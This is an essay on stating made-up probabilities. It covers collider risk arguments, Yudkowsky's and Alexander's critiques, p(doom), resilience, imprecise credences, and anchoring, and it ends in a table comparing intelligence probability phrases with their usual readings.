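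They have some evidence for P(not A). One study they cite estimated that if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would end in retraction. Other studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time. Physicists may be more careful, but famous mistakes have happened in each of the paper's three categories:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
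- **Model:** The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because they had ignored what one form of lithium would do.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Before physicists ran an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York, an influential study put the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The study relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

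The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this kind of argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but fixing it gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

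This matters for P(X | not A), for which nobody has data. The table varies only that probability and keeps the report's one in a billion and the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | about 6,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million | about 13 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion | about 6.5 |

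### Yudkowsky's complaints about the numbers

Yudkowsky complains that the speaker's figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. This is a bit unfair to the figure for the chance of a flaw, since retraction and error rates are based on data, though mostly from medicine. He is right about the chance of disaster given a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what value to give it.

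"Probing the Improbable" works backwards to avoid naming a probability of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000. Then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%, which the paper considers too bold to claim without a substantial argument. This is better than the version Yudkowsky heard, because it gives a threshold that people can argue about. It's also hard to be sure of staying under that threshold when you're ignorant, since even a 2% suspicion that the true figure was 10% would bring your average to 0.2%.

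But the case for a low figure is stronger than they allow. Most mistakes in a physics paper, such as a wrong sign or an outdated measurement of a star, would leave the Earth as safe as before. A disaster would also require the collider to make black holes that last instead of evaporating and that grow quickly. Whether the probability of all that is below 0.15% is again a judgement, though one informed by physics.

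Yudkowsky also complains that estimating one case hides the general rule behind it. He would rather debate whether to ban any physics experiment that nobody can be absolutely certain is safe. He thinks this framing would help people think of more consequences and remember more historical cases. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

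That works for pencils, but not for the next collider or a new kind of laboratory experiment, because someone can usually describe a way those could kill everyone. If each of them carried a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, regulators would have to stop a lot of science, and they should make that decision openly. So I think Yudkowsky's rule is worth debating.

But history is a poor guide to this question. No past experiment has ended the world, and, as Tegmark and Bostrom point out, nobody could have recorded one that did. Near misses are a better guide, and Castle Bravo would make most people more cautious.

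Yudkowsky's last complaint is that the figures create an illusion that another physics paper could change the decision. The speaker seemed to suggest doing a bit more analysis and then switching the machine on. Yudkowsky found this disingenuous, because no paper can remove the worry that the analysis is wrong. He gave a 75% probability, presumably as a joke, that the speaker's side would have made up the same numbers whatever physicists had published.

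Ord and colleagues have a good answer in principle. The doubt never disappears, but independent arguments shrink it. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. They praise Mangano's study, written with Steven Giddings, for being built this way:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once.
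2. If they didn't decay, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones. Those could be harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely if they don't decay.
3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to eat the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

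Yet Ord and colleagues say it would be very bold to put the chance of a flaw in this three-layered argument much below 1 in 1,000, the figure they gave an ordinary solid-looking report. They allow 1 in 10,000 only for the sake of argument. This is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted. The layers share authors and background physics, so they aren't fully independent. But with no way to work out how much each layer helps, Ord and colleagues give an estimate that hardly changes when the evidence improves.

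The collider has run for years without incident, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because survival was almost certain whether the probability of disaster was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Two years after Yudkowsky's essay, Alexander's (2010) *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* made the same point as the formula with fewer invented figures. It describes a hypothetical statistical model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. That is the confidence level inside the argument. Your confidence outside it should be much lower, because more than one time in a billion, a political scientist gets confused, a programmer leaves a bug in the code, or someone at the website swaps the candidates' names.

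He also suggests that if the argument fails, you should believe whatever you would have believed without it. If you knew nothing else about the election, that would be 50%. So if you think there's a 1% chance that the model is worthless, your confidence in the incumbent should be about 99.5%. The adjustment goes towards 50% because moving away from 50% takes strong evidence, and a possible flaw weakens the evidence. If a madman told you that an angel had promised the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance, you wouldn't accept the figure on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

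Some tiny probabilities don't need this adjustment. If Bob enters a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and you needn't raise it to allow for the chance that you've misunderstood the lottery. It might be rigged, but you have no more reason to think it's rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the parts of a living cell would come together by chance once in 10^4,478,296 tries, and concluded that God almost certainly made it. The arithmetic may be right, but the creationist didn't account for the chance that it was irrelevant. It applies only to a cell that assembles itself at random in one go, and biologists don't think life began that way.

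Some LessWrong commenters had made a milder version of this mistake about the collider, relying on cosmic rays to give odds of disaster as low as 1 in 10²⁵. Alexander replied that if you're 99% sure an argument is sound, it can lower your probability by a factor of a hundred at most. The simple cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a flaw, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to fly through the Earth, while one made by the collider might not. Giddings and Mangano had to use white dwarf stars to fix the argument.

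This only partly helps with the formula's missing figure. The belief you would fall back on is fairly clear for the election, but for the collider you'd need to know how dangerous it would have seemed if nobody had ever made a safety argument. That depends on whether you compare it with earlier colliders, all new technologies, or machines that someone has suggested might end the world. Alexander gives a good reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 10²⁵ but doesn't provide a number to replace it.

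### The lottery that worries him more

Yudkowsky admits that his attitude to the collider is inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by physicists switching on the collider, which suggests he puts the collider's risk below one in a million. But he would also say that he could not make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests he puts the risk above one in a million.

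To sharpen the conflict, suppose someone collects a million such statements, picks one at random, and destroys the world if it's false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of them to be false, so he should prefer the lottery. But if he feels about each statement as he does about the collider, he would rather stake the world on any one of them than play the lottery. These preferences conflict, because a random choice among options that are all better than the lottery can't be worse than the lottery.

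Alexander's distinction suggests that the lottery feels worse because its risk is explicit, and that Yudkowsky should worry more about the collider. But the problem could also be the million-statement test, which depends on which statements count as equally well supported. You could easily say "this ticket won't win" of a million lottery tickets and be wrong once. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky himself for the point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million. It's much harder to find a million separate claims about new physics, and anyone who tried would have to choose a reference class.

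Yudkowsky leaves the conflict unresolved. He says that changing one of his beliefs just to make them agree would be like finding that two of your maps disagree and scribbling on one until they match. That's sensible if you don't know which belief is wrong. But the example also shows that numbers can be useful, since he probably wouldn't have noticed the conflict if he had only said "surely".

### From the collider to p(doom)

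People who worry about AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Others often put Yudkowsky's close to certainty. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, for example, puts it at roughly 95–100%. Yet Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using the term, in a thread on X that the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* had reproduced in full by December 2025.

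Some of Yudkowsky's reasons are the ones he gave in 2008. He says he doesn't force his intuitions into numbers because doing so might harm his mind, and that most people lack the calibration training to give meaningful figures. He also says that people at parties used to swap made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and that after he spent two decades telling them to stop, they started swapping p(doom) estimates instead.

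His other, newer reasons are that people who give the same probability may expect completely different things to happen, and that a useful probability would depend on what people do. Suppose one person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90% if companies race ahead and 10% if governments stop them, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Another thinks it's 50% either way. Both will say 50%, but only the first has a reason to campaign for a ban. Yudkowsky adds that people use the number socially like an astrological sign, and that this doesn't help anyone think calmly about the facts.

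As in 2008, Yudkowsky proposes talking about policy instead, by asking people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether that meant leaving a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. This is a fair question, because no policy removes the risk completely, and you can't say what is sufficient without some idea of how much risk you'd accept.

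Another reader, who posts as Orthonormal, thought Yudkowsky had helped start the fashion with his post "Death with Dignity", in which he discussed humanity's chances in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that. On this scale, raising a chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is about as much progress as raising it from 1% to 2%. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting for changes in log-odds and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it.

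Yudkowsky has been consistent about not stating numbers. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim with no percentage. He still allows for a guess about how things will go, as long as people make it at the very end, after thinking about the separate questions.

Yudkowsky is less consistent about the danger he warned of in 2008, that a claim can sound more authoritative than its basis justifies. Saying that everyone will die sounds more certain than "95%", and readers turn it into a number anyway, as the Cosmos Institute's writer did. Another commenter on the LessWrong post, who thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, found it odd that someone with such strong opinions about AI takeover would object to people asking for a probability. Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but it also makes it harder to tell how much doubt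 he would accept.

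## How to say how firm a guess is

Listeners can't tell from a stated probability how much evidence the speaker has. Masrani and Chugg made this complaint about 50%, and an example with two coins makes it precise.

### Two coins at 50%

You have two coins. You know the first is fair because a laboratory has tossed it a million times. The second may be bent, and every chance of heads from 0% to 100% seems equally plausible to you, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Your credence that the next toss lands heads is 50% for both coins.

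Now suppose you toss each coin ten times and every toss lands heads. You should still give the first coin 50%, because ten tosses count for almost nothing against a million. The exception is if you start to suspect that the laboratory mixed up its coins, which is the same kind of doubt about a whole argument that came up with the collider. You should now give the second coin 11/12, or about 92%.

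The 11/12 comes from Bayes' rule. Call the second coin's unknown chance of heads p. A coin with chance p lands heads ten times running with probability p¹⁰, so each possible value of p now gets a weight proportional to p¹⁰. Your new credence is the average of p under those weights:

P(heads next) = ∫ p × p¹⁰ dp / ∫ p¹⁰ dp = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2).

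Only the first credence was resilient. One toss of the second coin would have moved you from 50% to 67% or 33%. After the ten heads, a tail would move you only from 92% to 85%, so your credence is now more resilient as well as higher.

Resilience matters if you can learn something before you decide. Suppose someone offers you £1 at even money on one toss and lets you pick the side. On average the bet is worth nothing with either coin. But if you can toss the second coin once for practice and then bet on the side that came up, you'll win two times in three, for an average gain of 33p. A practice toss is therefore worth up to 33p with the second coin and nothing with the fair one. Someone who has only heard "50%" can't tell whether a practice toss is worth anything.

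### Jaynes's distribution

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who taught probability by imagining a robot that reasons perfectly, had a way to describe the difference. If A is "the next toss lands heads", then A_p is the odd proposition that the probability of A is p whatever else you learn. The robot spreads its belief over the possible values of p, and its credence in A is the average of those values, weighted by belief. For the fair coin, all its belief is at 0.5. For the unknown coin, its belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is also 0.5.

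James Goulding used this idea against Alexander in the Slate Star Codex comments in 2013, quoting Jaynes's remark that the width of the spread determines how stable the robot's opinion is. Jaynes thought that no single number fully describes this stability, but that the variance describes it well once the spread has a clear peak. For the second coin, ten heads reduce the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from 0.29 to 0.08.

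Goulding thought people already had a convention for showing how firm a guess is. If your spread is narrow you say "0.5", and if it's wide you say something vague. He wanted to keep this convention partly because it had evolved over a long time, so he trusted it more than a rule somebody had designed. He also asked how listeners who have never read Jaynes would tell the two cases apart if people said "0.05" in both. A commenter called komponisto replied that listeners should stop assuming that a number comes from data, since a speaker who got it from a technical manual can say so. Goulding answered that most people do associate probability with frequencies, and that wishing otherwise won't change this.

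Goulding is right about the listeners. But under the convention, a phrase like "rather unlikely" has to convey both that the chance is about 5% and that the speaker hasn't looked into it, and a listener may take it to mean a well-researched 25%. He also conceded that numbers seem fine when the spread is obviously wide.

### Words, ranges and ratings

The table shows how to describe the next toss of each coin using each of the usual remedies, before anyone has tossed the second coin.

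| Remedy | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 50% | 50% |
| Word | "an even chance" | "could go either way" |
| Range | 50% | 5–95% |
| Number with resilience | 50%, and one toss won't change it | 50%, but one toss will move it by 17 points |
| Likelihood and confidence | 50%, high confidence | 50%, low confidence |

Describing a probability in words works worst when someone has to act on the description. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells a story about the 1961 American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. An adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" and later said he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy took the phrase more positively. Kennedy also couldn't tell from the phrase how much evidence the adviser had.

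In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) asked AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for probability ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has such a glossary, in which "very likely" means above 90%, but readers tend to take it as 65–75%. Even if everyone learned the glossary, a well-tested 95% and a hunch of 95% would both be called "very likely", because the terms standardise only the likelihood and not how firm the estimate is.

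If you use a range to show how firm a guess is, people need to know what it is a range of. For the unknown coin, 5–95% means you are 90% sure that the coin's real chance of heads is in that range. A few thousand tosses would settle this. A war or a famine either happens or doesn't, and has no such underlying chance that anyone can measure.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a range like 30–50% for a single event was formally wrong. If you are half convinced by a theory that gives 30% and half by one that gives 50%, your credence is 40%. Another reader used such ranges to mean where his credence would probably end up if he thought for longer. That makes sense if you explain it, but you still need a central figure to decide anything. The computer warranty was worth buying if the chance of a breakdown was above 20%, so someone who says "10–45%" has told you that more research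 might change the decision, but not which way to choose today.

Giving a range doesn't seem to make people trust the speaker much less. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, which covers research on public trust, reports that people who see numerical uncertainty become less confident in the number but don't lose trust in its source. That research was about uncertainty in facts and statistics, though, so it may not apply to someone who made the number up.

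Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes keeping the exact number and stating how resilient it is, rather than rounding a shaky 12% to "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely". Rounding loses information, and an early error carries through the whole calculation. If you round a 12% risk of famine down to 10%, your estimate of what famine prevention achieves may come out a sixth too low. Rounding also signals doubt poorly, because "10%" sometimes means exactly 10%. Lewis suggests something like "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6%". You can also compare yourself with a better forecaster and say, for example, that you're 95% sure a group of superforecasters would give a figure between 0% and 45%.

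His example is the local time in a place you've never heard of. You might put the chance that it's before noon there at 50%, as you would for heads in a coin toss, but a few seconds online would move your estimate to nearly 0% or 100%.

Statements like these have to obey the rules of probability too. Lewis gives the example of a guess of 0.37 that might go "up or down by a factor of 2" after an hour's thought, to 0.74 or 0.185. If you expected your guess to rise on average, you should raise it now, so halving has to be twice as likely as doubling (1/3 × 0.74 + 2/3 × 0.185 = 0.37). Few people who say "a factor of two either way" mean that halving is twice as likely.

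You also have to name the evidence you might get. An hour of thought won't change your credence about the unknown coin, but one toss will change it by 17 points. Someone who says only "I don't expect to change my mind" may already have excellent evidence or may have no way of getting any.

A statement of resilience is also a guess, and someone who is well calibrated about events may be badly calibrated about their own changes of mind. Lewis points out that you can check this by writing down how far you expect to move, doing the extra work and comparing. This works even for events in 2100, because you don't have to wait for the outcome. But it measures only how well you predict yourself, so a stubborn person who correctly expects never to change their mind would get a perfect score.

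Some readers worried that most people would hear "12%" and ignore any words about how firm the guess is. One imagined telling a man in a pub that the chance of famine in Sudan was 12.4%, and expected the man to take him for an expert. Lewis replied that if listeners are going to fix on a number, it may as well be the more accurate one. He agreed that the extra words aren't worth adding for small matters, and that "back in quarter of an hour-ish" will do if you're going into town.

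American intelligence analysts often state how likely something is and then, separately, whether their confidence is high, moderate or low. In 2011, officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, discusses the case. It argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one figure, which is clearer and logically no different, and that a confidence rating is most useful if it shows how far that figure might shift with new information. Obama needed only the single figure if he had to decide that night, but he also needed the rating if he could wait a month for better surveillance.

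*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) splits confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information would change the estimate. National security professionals in its experiment treated the three differently when they judged risky decisions. This split deals with the weakness in Lewis's proposal. The evidence is poor for both the unknown coin and a war in 2100, but a few tosses would improve the evidence about the coin at once, while the evidence about the war will stay poor for years. A single label of "low confidence" covers both cases. It is also easy to mishear "a 90% chance, with low confidence" as "probably not".

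### Whether a credence should be exact

Lewis, Friedman and Zeckhauser all assume that there's one best figure at the centre, which some philosophers deny. The 11/12 for the second coin depended on the uniform prior, which you chose because nothing seemed better. If you had started by thinking that the coin was probably close to fair, with as much confidence as if you'd already seen nine heads and nine tails, ten heads would have raised your estimate only to 67%. You know nothing about the coin that shows which starting point is right.

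*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a man on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and 54%, 91% and 18% all look wrong.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, quotes several others who conclude that your credence should be a range, such as 10% to 80%, or a whole set of probability functions. One of them, Mark Kaplan, calls the demand for exact credences "the sin of false precision". Another, James Joyce, says the set should contain every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. On this view, imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. Such a range differs from one that reflects how far you expect your credence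 to move with more thought.

Elga thinks they are wrong, and his argument uses two bets on some statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow":

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it's false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it's false.

You know in advance that someone will offer you bet A and then bet B. You care only about money, and you'll learn nothing about H between the two offers. If you take both bets, you'll win one and lose the other, and you'll be $5 up whether or not H is true. So it's irrational to refuse both.

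If your credence in H is a single number p, you'll never refuse both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one of them is therefore positive for every p. But if your credence is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other. It then seems permissible to take or leave each bet, so you could refuse both and miss the $5 you would be sure to make by taking both.

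Defenders of imprecise credences therefore need a rule for choosing, and Elga rejects each one he can think of. The first is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. That makes a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45 to you, and if the evidence can't justify an exact credence, it's hard to see how it justifies an exact price. The second is that refusing A narrows your range to 60–80%. By the same reasoning, choosing a raincoat when a suede jacket would have been just as reasonable would have to make you more confident of rain. The third is that refusing A commits you to taking B. Elga replies that if you care only about money, having refused A gives you no reason to treat B differently, because B's possible payoffs are the same as if you had never been offered A.

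Philosophers have attacked this argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, say that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make a series of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a cautious rule that picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Each bet fails this test on its own, because A's expected value could be −$5 (at 80%) and B's could be −$7.50 (at 10%). But someone who looks ahead will see that adding B to A guarantees $5, so they'll take both.

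The permissive rule, which makes each bet optional, is harder to defend. You could refuse A because you plan to take B, and then refuse B because it's optional. This problem came up on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, when Grilo posted an AI-written summary of Elga's paper and endorsed its conclusion. A reader, Evan, argued that someone who knows both bets are coming has four options (A, B, both or neither) and can rule out "neither" without any credence in H. He added that rational people who plan to take B won't change their minds unless they learn something new. Grilo objected, in an AI-written reply, that by the time you're considering B, you've already dealt with A and only two options remain. The reply also included the objection that Evan's point about changing your mind assumes you can rank all the options, which people with imprecise credences often can't.

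Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are vague in the way "tall" is. You would then have to take at least one of Elga's bets, even if there's no fact about which exact credence you have, because every exact credence you might count as having would require it.

Elga has shown that people with imprecise credences need a good rule for choosing, but probably not that they can't have one. Even if he's right, his conclusion would do little to justify most guessed probabilities. It applies to perfectly rational agents, and he allows that several exact credences may be reasonable on the same evidence. He gives no reason to prefer 54% to 18% in his toothpaste example.

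### Consequences nobody can foresee

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton says he thinks most people already accept some imprecision. He imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". If that answer is silly, he says, the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in a particular case. The imprecision might be a few percentage points for rain, but he thinks it could be severe for the effects of your actions on everyone who will ever live.

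Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, developed this idea in a series of posts in 2025. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) summarises the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another because it's better for everyone, counting all people equally, you need grounds to expect better total consequences. Second, if your understanding of those consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds, and neither an exact expected value nor a looser best guess will provide them. Third, our understanding is that coarse, partly because there are possibilities we've never thought of. Someone who promoted coal mining in 1750 couldn't have assigned any probability to global warming.

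In the 2025 post *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni applies this to expected values, which become ranges. In his view, you may prefer one action to another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the details. He thinks this never happens for far-reaching projects, including work to make AI safer. He concludes that concern for everyone's welfare gives you no reason to choose any action over any other, though you can still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

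This is a much stronger claim than that guesses about the far future are shaky. DiGiovanni rejects the obvious reply that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall isn't the same as knowing that they balance exactly. He could say that if you gave the unknown coin 50% out of ignorance, you'd have no more reason for 50% than for 49%.

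A reader called Arepo challenged DiGiovanni on this in the comments on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), which launched an essay competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument. Arepo said that an uncomfortable feeling of arbitrariness is no reason to give up exact credences, since every belief rests on something you can't justify further. He added that calculating with exact credences works well for short-term decisions, and that he saw no difference in principle between those and long-term ones. DiGiovanni replied that having no reason to pick one number over many others is a strong objection to picking it. He thinks everyday beliefs should be imprecise too, but that everyday decisions seldom depend on the imprecision. Karnofsky's COVID-19 calculation fits this, since the visit might be worth it whether it shortened his life by one hour or two. But this means the case against best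 guesses depends on how wide the ranges are, and DiGiovanni has to judge that without data, as everyone else does.

The competition drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Clifton, found promising ideas but didn't change their minds much. They withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000.

The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted imprecise credences and argued that they still justify some preferences. For example, suppose you may take only one of Elga's bets, and your credence p in H runs from 10% to 80%. Neither bet beats refusing across the whole range. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between them, your expected gain is half of 15 − 25p plus half of 25p − 10, which is $2.50 whatever p is. So you should prefer tossing the coin to refusing, even with no exact credence in H. Thornley applies the same reasoning to rule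 out any action that isn't best under any of your probability functions.

Clifton liked the argument but doubted how much it would help with real choices. The same action can be best under one reasonable set of probabilities and terrible under another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might look best on some assumptions, while others would favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

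Magnus Vinding objected to the rule that an action must win under every reasonable assumption, because a single assumption under which it doesn't win is then enough to turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one action's expected value runs from −1 to 9 and another's from −2 to 2, the midpoints are 4 and 0 and the half-widths are 5 and 2, so the first is better to a degree of 4/7. The formula requires the endpoints of each range, and Clifton doubts that anyone can give them for consequences on this scale.

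## What a stated number does to its audience

Alexander wanted speakers to label their guesses. Labels such as "low confidence" help only if listeners pay attention to them, and critics of guessed probabilities doubt that they do. James Goulding would take "a fairly small chance" of a breakdown to mean that the speaker hasn't looked into it, and "0.05" to mean that the speaker is some kind of expert. Komponisto wanted listeners to stop making this inference.

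Other commenters on Slate Star Codex thought the problem lay partly in the notation. Army1987 thought 0.05 sounded like an obviously rounded number, but that "1 in 20" would have been more natural. yli said that people happily rate their confidence from 0 to 10 but think you're strange if you ask for a number from 0.0 to 1.0. Goulding answered that people treat a score out of ten as a rough ranking, like a film rating, but expect a number between 0 and 1 to come from statistics or an experiment. If he's right, the same guess can seem more or less authoritative depending on how it's written.

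Alexander also distinguished between using a made-up number and announcing it. His forgetful doctor can put a guess into Bayes' rule, but if she recites it to the patient, she claims knowledge she doesn't have. But guesses don't always stay private, and the labels marking them as guesses get lost. The commenter who had asked for sensitivity analyses imagined a student leaving a rationality class convinced that it's fine to invent numbers when arguing with people who are wrong.

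Critics claim that any number listeners hear pulls their own estimates towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. They also claim that a number makes the speaker seem more expert, or the evidence seem stronger, than they really are. Psychologists have tested both claims, though seldom with the kind of number that rationalists argue about.

### Anchoring

In the best-known experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65, although everyone had watched the number come from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the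 effect.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too soon. This can happen even if nobody supplies the number. They gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product in the opposite order. The students only had time to work out the first few steps and guess from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who started with 8 and 512 for those who started with 1, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

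A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant to guessed probabilities. For each of 24 quantities, one group named a value that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low, or too high. For example, someone might say that there was a 10% chance that the air distance from New Delhi to Peking was more than 3,000 miles. A second group saw the first group's median value and gave odds on whether the true figure was above or below it. The odds should have been about 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. Tversky and Kahneman thought the second group had started from even odds and hadn't moved far enough. This makes it harder to believe that people have a single credence before anyone asks for it, since the credence came out as 90% or 75% depending on the question.

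Rationalists know these results well. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay in the Sequences, opens by giving the reader the wheel question and the multiplication problem. In 2014 Many Labs, a large replication project, put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, and the anchors strongly affected the answers to all four. Knowing about anchoring doesn't give much protection. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues reported in 1996 that people found the effect hard to avoid even after a warning. People who knew more about the subject of the question were less susceptible, but hardly anyone knows much about the questions for which people make up numbers.

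The number on the wheel has no connection to African countries, so any movement towards it is a mistake. But Yoshua Bengio knows a lot about AI, so a reader who moves towards his estimate of a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe may just be learning from him. To show that the number itself had shifted readers' views, you'd have to give two groups the same argument from the same expert, with 5% in one version and 20% in the other, and compare their estimates afterwards. Laboratory results on anchoring make a gap likely, but they don't show how large it would be after a few weeks in which readers also met other numbers and objections.

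### Sounding like an expert

Goulding's reaction to "0.05" has some support. In 2014 the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer reported that people thought those who gave precise answers were more confident than those who gave round ones, and preferred help from the precise group in a game of guessing prices. This fits the worry of Lewis's critic that a man in a pub would take "12.4%" as a sign of expertise. But the finding may not extend to the chance of a famine, which, unlike a price, has no exact value for an expert to know.

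Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a reason for the inference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Most probabilities people come across have some method behind them. An insurer's figure for your risk of a car accident, for example, comes from records of similar drivers. So people get used to trusting claims about risk more when they come with a number, even if it is only a guess. This makes komponisto's demand harder to meet, because listeners would have to give up a habit that usually serves them well.

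Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what you'd do if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. You'd ask for their evidence. They use the example to show that a probability has no authority by itself, but it also shows that listeners don't believe just any number. A number probably has the most influence when the claim is already somewhat plausible and the listener can't check it.

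### What readers hear in "likely"

Listeners also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the CIA office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but he found that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

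In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. Analysts have argued about the idea since. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it didn't condone percentages, and gave them 34 terms to use instead.

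The table compares a scale that American intelligence adopted in 2007 with what people usually take its words to mean, based on averages from a 1990 review of earlier studies. The scale divides the range from 0% to 100% into seven equal parts. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses both sets of figures.

| Phrase | Meaning on the scale | Average reading |
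|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 86–100% | 86% |
| Very likely | 71–86% | 85% |
| Likely | 57–71% | 69% |
| Even chance | 43–57% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 29–43% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 14–29% | 8% |

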